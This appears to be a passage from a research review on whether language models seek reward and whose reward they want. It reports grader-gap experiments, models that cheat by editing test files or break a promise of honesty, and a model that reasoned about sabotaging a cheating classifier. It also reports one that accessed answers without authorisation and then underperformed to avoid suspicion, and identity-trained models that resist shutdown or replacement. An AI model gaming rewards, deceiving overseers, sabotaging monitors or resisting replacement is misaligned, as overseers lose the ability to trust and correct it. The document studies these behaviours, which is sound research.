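Guaranteed reward also weakens an own-reward agent's reason to work. Redwood Research hopes that a model with mostly good motives would be more helpful once it no longer had to chase its score, but accepts that guaranteed reward could make models less useful. A model that wanted only reward would have no reason to do the task well if all its reward were guaranteed. Developers could instead guarantee 0.9 and make the last 0.1 depend on the quality of the work. An agent whose honest work earned half of the last 0.1 would get 0.95. If it forged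 its score, it would get 1 if nobody noticed and 0 if somebody did, so forging would give it more reward on average only if the chance of being caught were below 5%. If the whole reward depended on quality, the same agent would get 0.5 for honest work, and forging would give it more on average at any chance below 50%.

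## What do experiments on language models show?

Experiments on language models have mostly tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards, which is a more basic question than whose reward it wants. Even this dependence is hard to observe, because a model that cares about the grader and one that cares about the task behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

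Researchers can sometimes test for reward-seeking by telling a model that its grader prefers something unusual and watching what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contains a stray block of metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. But capable models are often suspicious of such claims. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 noticed that the user wanted different code from what the grader would reward, decided that it was in a test and wrote the user's version. It may have cared about the user, or it may have guessed that the real grader would approve.

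### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way around this problem. Højmark and colleagues put the claim in invented articles, memos and transcripts instead of the prompt, then trained the model further on those documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning. The documents might describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to Python code that uses double quotes. They describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model has no example to copy. The researchers wrote about 4,600 documents for each world.

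Their early attempts, which gave the model a belief about only one authority, failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law requires list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python). The model inferred that the leadership supported EU law and started writing comprehensions. A model that learned only what the grader liked could similarly infer that users liked it.

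The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader G prefers some feature f and that another authority D prefers its opposite, ¬f. The other copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the difference in how often the two copies produce f as the grader gap:

Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

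For example, if the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model follows the other authority.

Many of the published results use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of the rate p. Log-odds adjust for the fact that a feature that already appears 98% of the time can't become much more common. A rise from 98% to 99% is an increase of 0.70 in log-odds, larger than the 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

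To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority the model was trained to please. With the grader set against the user, for instance, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already leaned that way and this version had learned to please its new authority least thoroughly. That is plausible, but it means a change in the gap is easier to interpret than the gap's size.

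### The rise during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they finetuned 36 models to cover three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

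On average, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If the later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents, those other gaps should have grown too. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and it was seen in only one training run.

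Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

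| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to deceive. It became mostly honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, but learning that its developers wanted honesty had little effect. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced trouble unless it falsified regulatory reports. Because these checkpoints had no safety training, the figures may not apply to the models OpenAI released.

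### Models that cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks checked only by unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Averaged over the three pairings that include the grader, the gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

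The two cheating models differ in a way that is relevant to Turner's warning against inferring a desire for reward from cheating. Both edit test files, but only one greatly changes its coding style when it learns what the grader likes. The documents never mentioned test files, so that model seems to have learned something more general than a trick. Redwood Research had already noticed that the gpt-oss model was quicker to learn to pursue reward and reasoned about it more openly.

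Højmark and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Models often fail to recall the invented facts during complicated tasks, so a small gap may mean that the model didn't learn the facts well from the documents. The extra training could change a model in unintended ways. Future models may also recognise invented facts and hide their reaction.

### Grader awareness in system cards

Anthropic ran a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, according to the model's system card (the developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks). These signs appeared even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

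Anthropic (2026) released its next large model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of its system card, the model's internal representations differ between environments that are easy to exploit and those that are hard to exploit, and its unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward and its behaviour changed, mostly in superficial ways such as using fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage.

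A model can know that it is being graded without wanting the grader's approval, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked and still care mainly about the subject. A model can also care about more than its score. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It may have been trying to avoid losing reward if someone caught it, or to avoid another consequence, such as retraining.

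### Why the grader gap doesn't reveal whose reward

An agent would show a grader gap on any of the three readings. Suppose it believes its grader prefers double quotes. An own-reward agent uses them to raise its score. An any-reward agent uses them because its score is part of the total and its choice of quotes doesn't affect any other score. A register agent uses them if its score goes into the register it cares about.

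Meinke accepts this, since his measure leaves open whether a model thinks of the grader, its weight updates or a memory location.

Researchers could adapt the method by varying who receives the reward. One copy of the model would learn that double quotes raise the score of the instance writing the code, while single quotes raise the score of an instance working on another task. The other copy would learn the reverse. An own-reward agent would favour whichever style raised its own score, and an any-reward agent would have no preference if the two rewards were equal.

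If the model showed no preference, the result would be hard to interpret, because it could also mean that the model had forgotten the documents. Making the other instance's reward twice as large would be better. The any-reward agent should then favour the other instance, which is the opposite of the own-reward agent's preference.

### The model that weakened a classifier

The most suggestive evidence about whose reward a model wants comes from the cheating model that Meinke discussed, which tried to sabotage research on preventing cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on it in November 2025. They had taught the model about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. When they asked it to write the prompt for a classifier that would detect cheating and other worrying reasoning, it reasoned about how to make the classifier subtly worse.

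Nobody was going to use the classifier on that episode, so an agent that wanted reward only for its current episode would have gained nothing by weakening it, and would have lost reward if a grader noticed the poor work.

That counts against the narrowest own-reward reading, but not against the model wanting reward for all its instances, or wanting any reward. Even a register agent would have a reason to weaken the classifier if it expected scores from later episodes to be written to the same place.

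The model might also have had no stable desire for reward and kept behaving as it thought a cheater would. Meinke calls the case mild evidence, which seems about right.

Changing what the classifier is for would narrow the possibilities. If it were for a rival company's model, a model that cared only about its own instances should write a good one, while an any-reward agent should still weaken it. If it were for detecting spam, neither would have a reason to do bad work. A model that sabotaged all three classifiers would probably have a general tendency to sabotage.

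An older Anthropic study also found tampering that training had not directly taught. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that the models could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. A small share of the time, the resulting models rewrote the code for their own reward. The study mainly tested whether small forms of cheating lead to larger ones. It can't distinguish the readings, because rewriting the code raised the model's own reward, both the total and the stored number.

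### Models that set their own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in a sentence. In one version of the experiment, the grade became the model's reward, which made forgery easy. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality.

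After 500 rounds of training with REINFORCE, Llama's reward for summaries had reached about 0.95 when it set its own reward, but the measured quality of the summaries was only about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside and Llama did not grade itself.

On summaries, the models were overconfident even when the grade wasn't the reward. The average grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55 in that case, and by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Control over the reward had a clearer effect on film reviews, where the excess was about 0.20 with control and close to zero or negative without it. Mistral kept 75% accuracy in arithmetic while also inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and learn to exaggerate at the same time.

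These results fit the theory that an agent will fake its reward if it can, but they don't show that the models wanted reward. REINFORCE strengthens whatever precedes a high reward, so it would strengthen writing a 1 just as it strengthens pulling a lever. The grade also doesn't show which of the three readings is right, because it raises the model's own reward, the total reward and the number in the register.

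### Which instances count as "me"

An own-reward agent needs some way to decide which instances count as itself, and this seems easy to change. *The Artificial Self* gave models an identity and asked them to rate switching to other identities. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends that experiment to identities that contradict themselves. Some models given such an identity in a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) preferred to keep it even when they could switch to a coherent one. This preference was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

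In a larger experiment, described in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) used training to change models' identities. They wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five things a model could mean by "I": its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues defined the self and specified when it would end, but contained no preferences or recommended actions. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on each set, then asked them to choose between options in imaginary situations.

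In one situation, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical deployment running elsewhere or an unrelated model. The table shows some of the average results.

| What the model learned that "I" means | Says an identical deployment is "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
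| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The model that identified with its weights would usually give up its own process if the same weights survived elsewhere, while the one that identified with its running instance usually wouldn't.

Identity also affected how often models chose to copy or continue themselves. The original models approved an unnecessary copy of their own deployment 15% of the time, compared with 42% to 53% for the models that identified with weights, family, goals or preferences. When they could configure their successor, the models that identified with a family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time. The original models did so 4% of the time and otherwise had it follow the operator.

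If a model like this also wanted its own reward, its identity might determine which instances' reward it wanted. A model that identified with its weights would want reward for every instance with those weights, while one that identified with its running instance would want it only for that instance. Hao and Ho didn't test this, since none of their situations involved reward. Their models also only stated choices in single conversations, and Hao and Ho trained each version just once.

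Their results bear on two of Woodruff and Mallen's assumptions. A few thousand sentences of training changed what the models called themselves, which supports the assumption that a model's sense of self is malleable. But the original models almost never called an identical deployment "me", which counts somewhat against the idea that models start out with a wide self. (A model may still favour its copies in practice without calling them "me".)

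### Tests that would separate the readings

Researchers could offer reward to another instance, disconnect the register that used to hold the model's score, or honestly offer the model control of its own reward. The table shows what four kinds of agent should do in each case, assuming they believe what the researchers tell them.

| What the agent wants | Gives up 0.1 so that a copy gains 0.3 | Gives up 0.1 so that a rival's model gains 0.3 | Which score file it tampers with after the move | Accepts control of its reward |
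| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own reward in this episode | No | No | New | Yes |
| Reward for all instances with its weights | Yes | No | New | No |
| Any reward | Yes | Yes | New | Yes |
| A high number in the old file | No | No | Old | Only if it can reach the file |

The most direct test of whose reward a model wants is to let it earn reward for another instance. The other instance must be unable to return the favour, since an agent that seeks only its own reward might otherwise help a copy because it expects the copy to do the same. The reward should also be real, meaning that the trainers use it to update the other instance. Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewarded but never who received the reward, and Hao and Ho offered no reward.

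To disconnect the register, engineers could train a model whose score is always recorded in one file, then start recording it in another. They would leave the old file in place, tell the model about the change and make both files editable. An agent that wants a high number in the old file should keep trying to raise that number, while other agents should lose interest in the file.

A model might also keep editing the old file out of habit. The engineers could check this by blocking the usual way of editing it. If the model then found another way to edit the file, even though it could say that training no longer used it, habit would be a poor explanation. Højmark and colleagues remark that a reward-seeker would stop trying to pass unit tests if it learned that they no longer affected its reward, but they tested coding style and honesty instead.

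Redwood Research proposes the remaining test, which it calls an honest test. Developers would put a model in an isolated environment, give it full control of its weights and training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. They would tell it the truth, including that they may decide not to deploy it if it misbehaves.

Suppose a model would get a reward of 0.6 for honest work and 1 for setting its own reward. If it sets its own reward, the developers will replace it with a rival's model for the next 1,000 episodes, each of which would give 0.6 to whichever model did the work. An agent that wants reward only for this episode would set its own reward, because it would gain 0.4. An agent that wants reward for all its instances would do the honest work, because it would otherwise lose 600 later. An any-reward agent would set its own reward too, because the rival's model would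 still collect the 600. Once it had control, it might use spare computers to reward other learners, which would distinguish it from an agent that wanted only its own reward.

A model might refuse the offer because it wants to finish its work or because it wants reward for its copies. Redwood Research also describes influence-seekers, which want to remain in use and would refuse to avoid revealing themselves. An agent that wanted reward only for this episode would also refuse if it didn't trust the offer. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the developers would interrupt it and leave it with nothing, accepting would be worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 from honest work.

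A model's acceptance can also be misleading, since a helpful model might take the offer as an instruction. Developers could reduce this risk by offering high reward for something plainly harmful or useless, so that the model wouldn't see accepting as helpful.

Redwood Research does not report running the test. It suggests that developers first build a reputation for keeping promises, and warns against training models on the results, because a reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the next offer.
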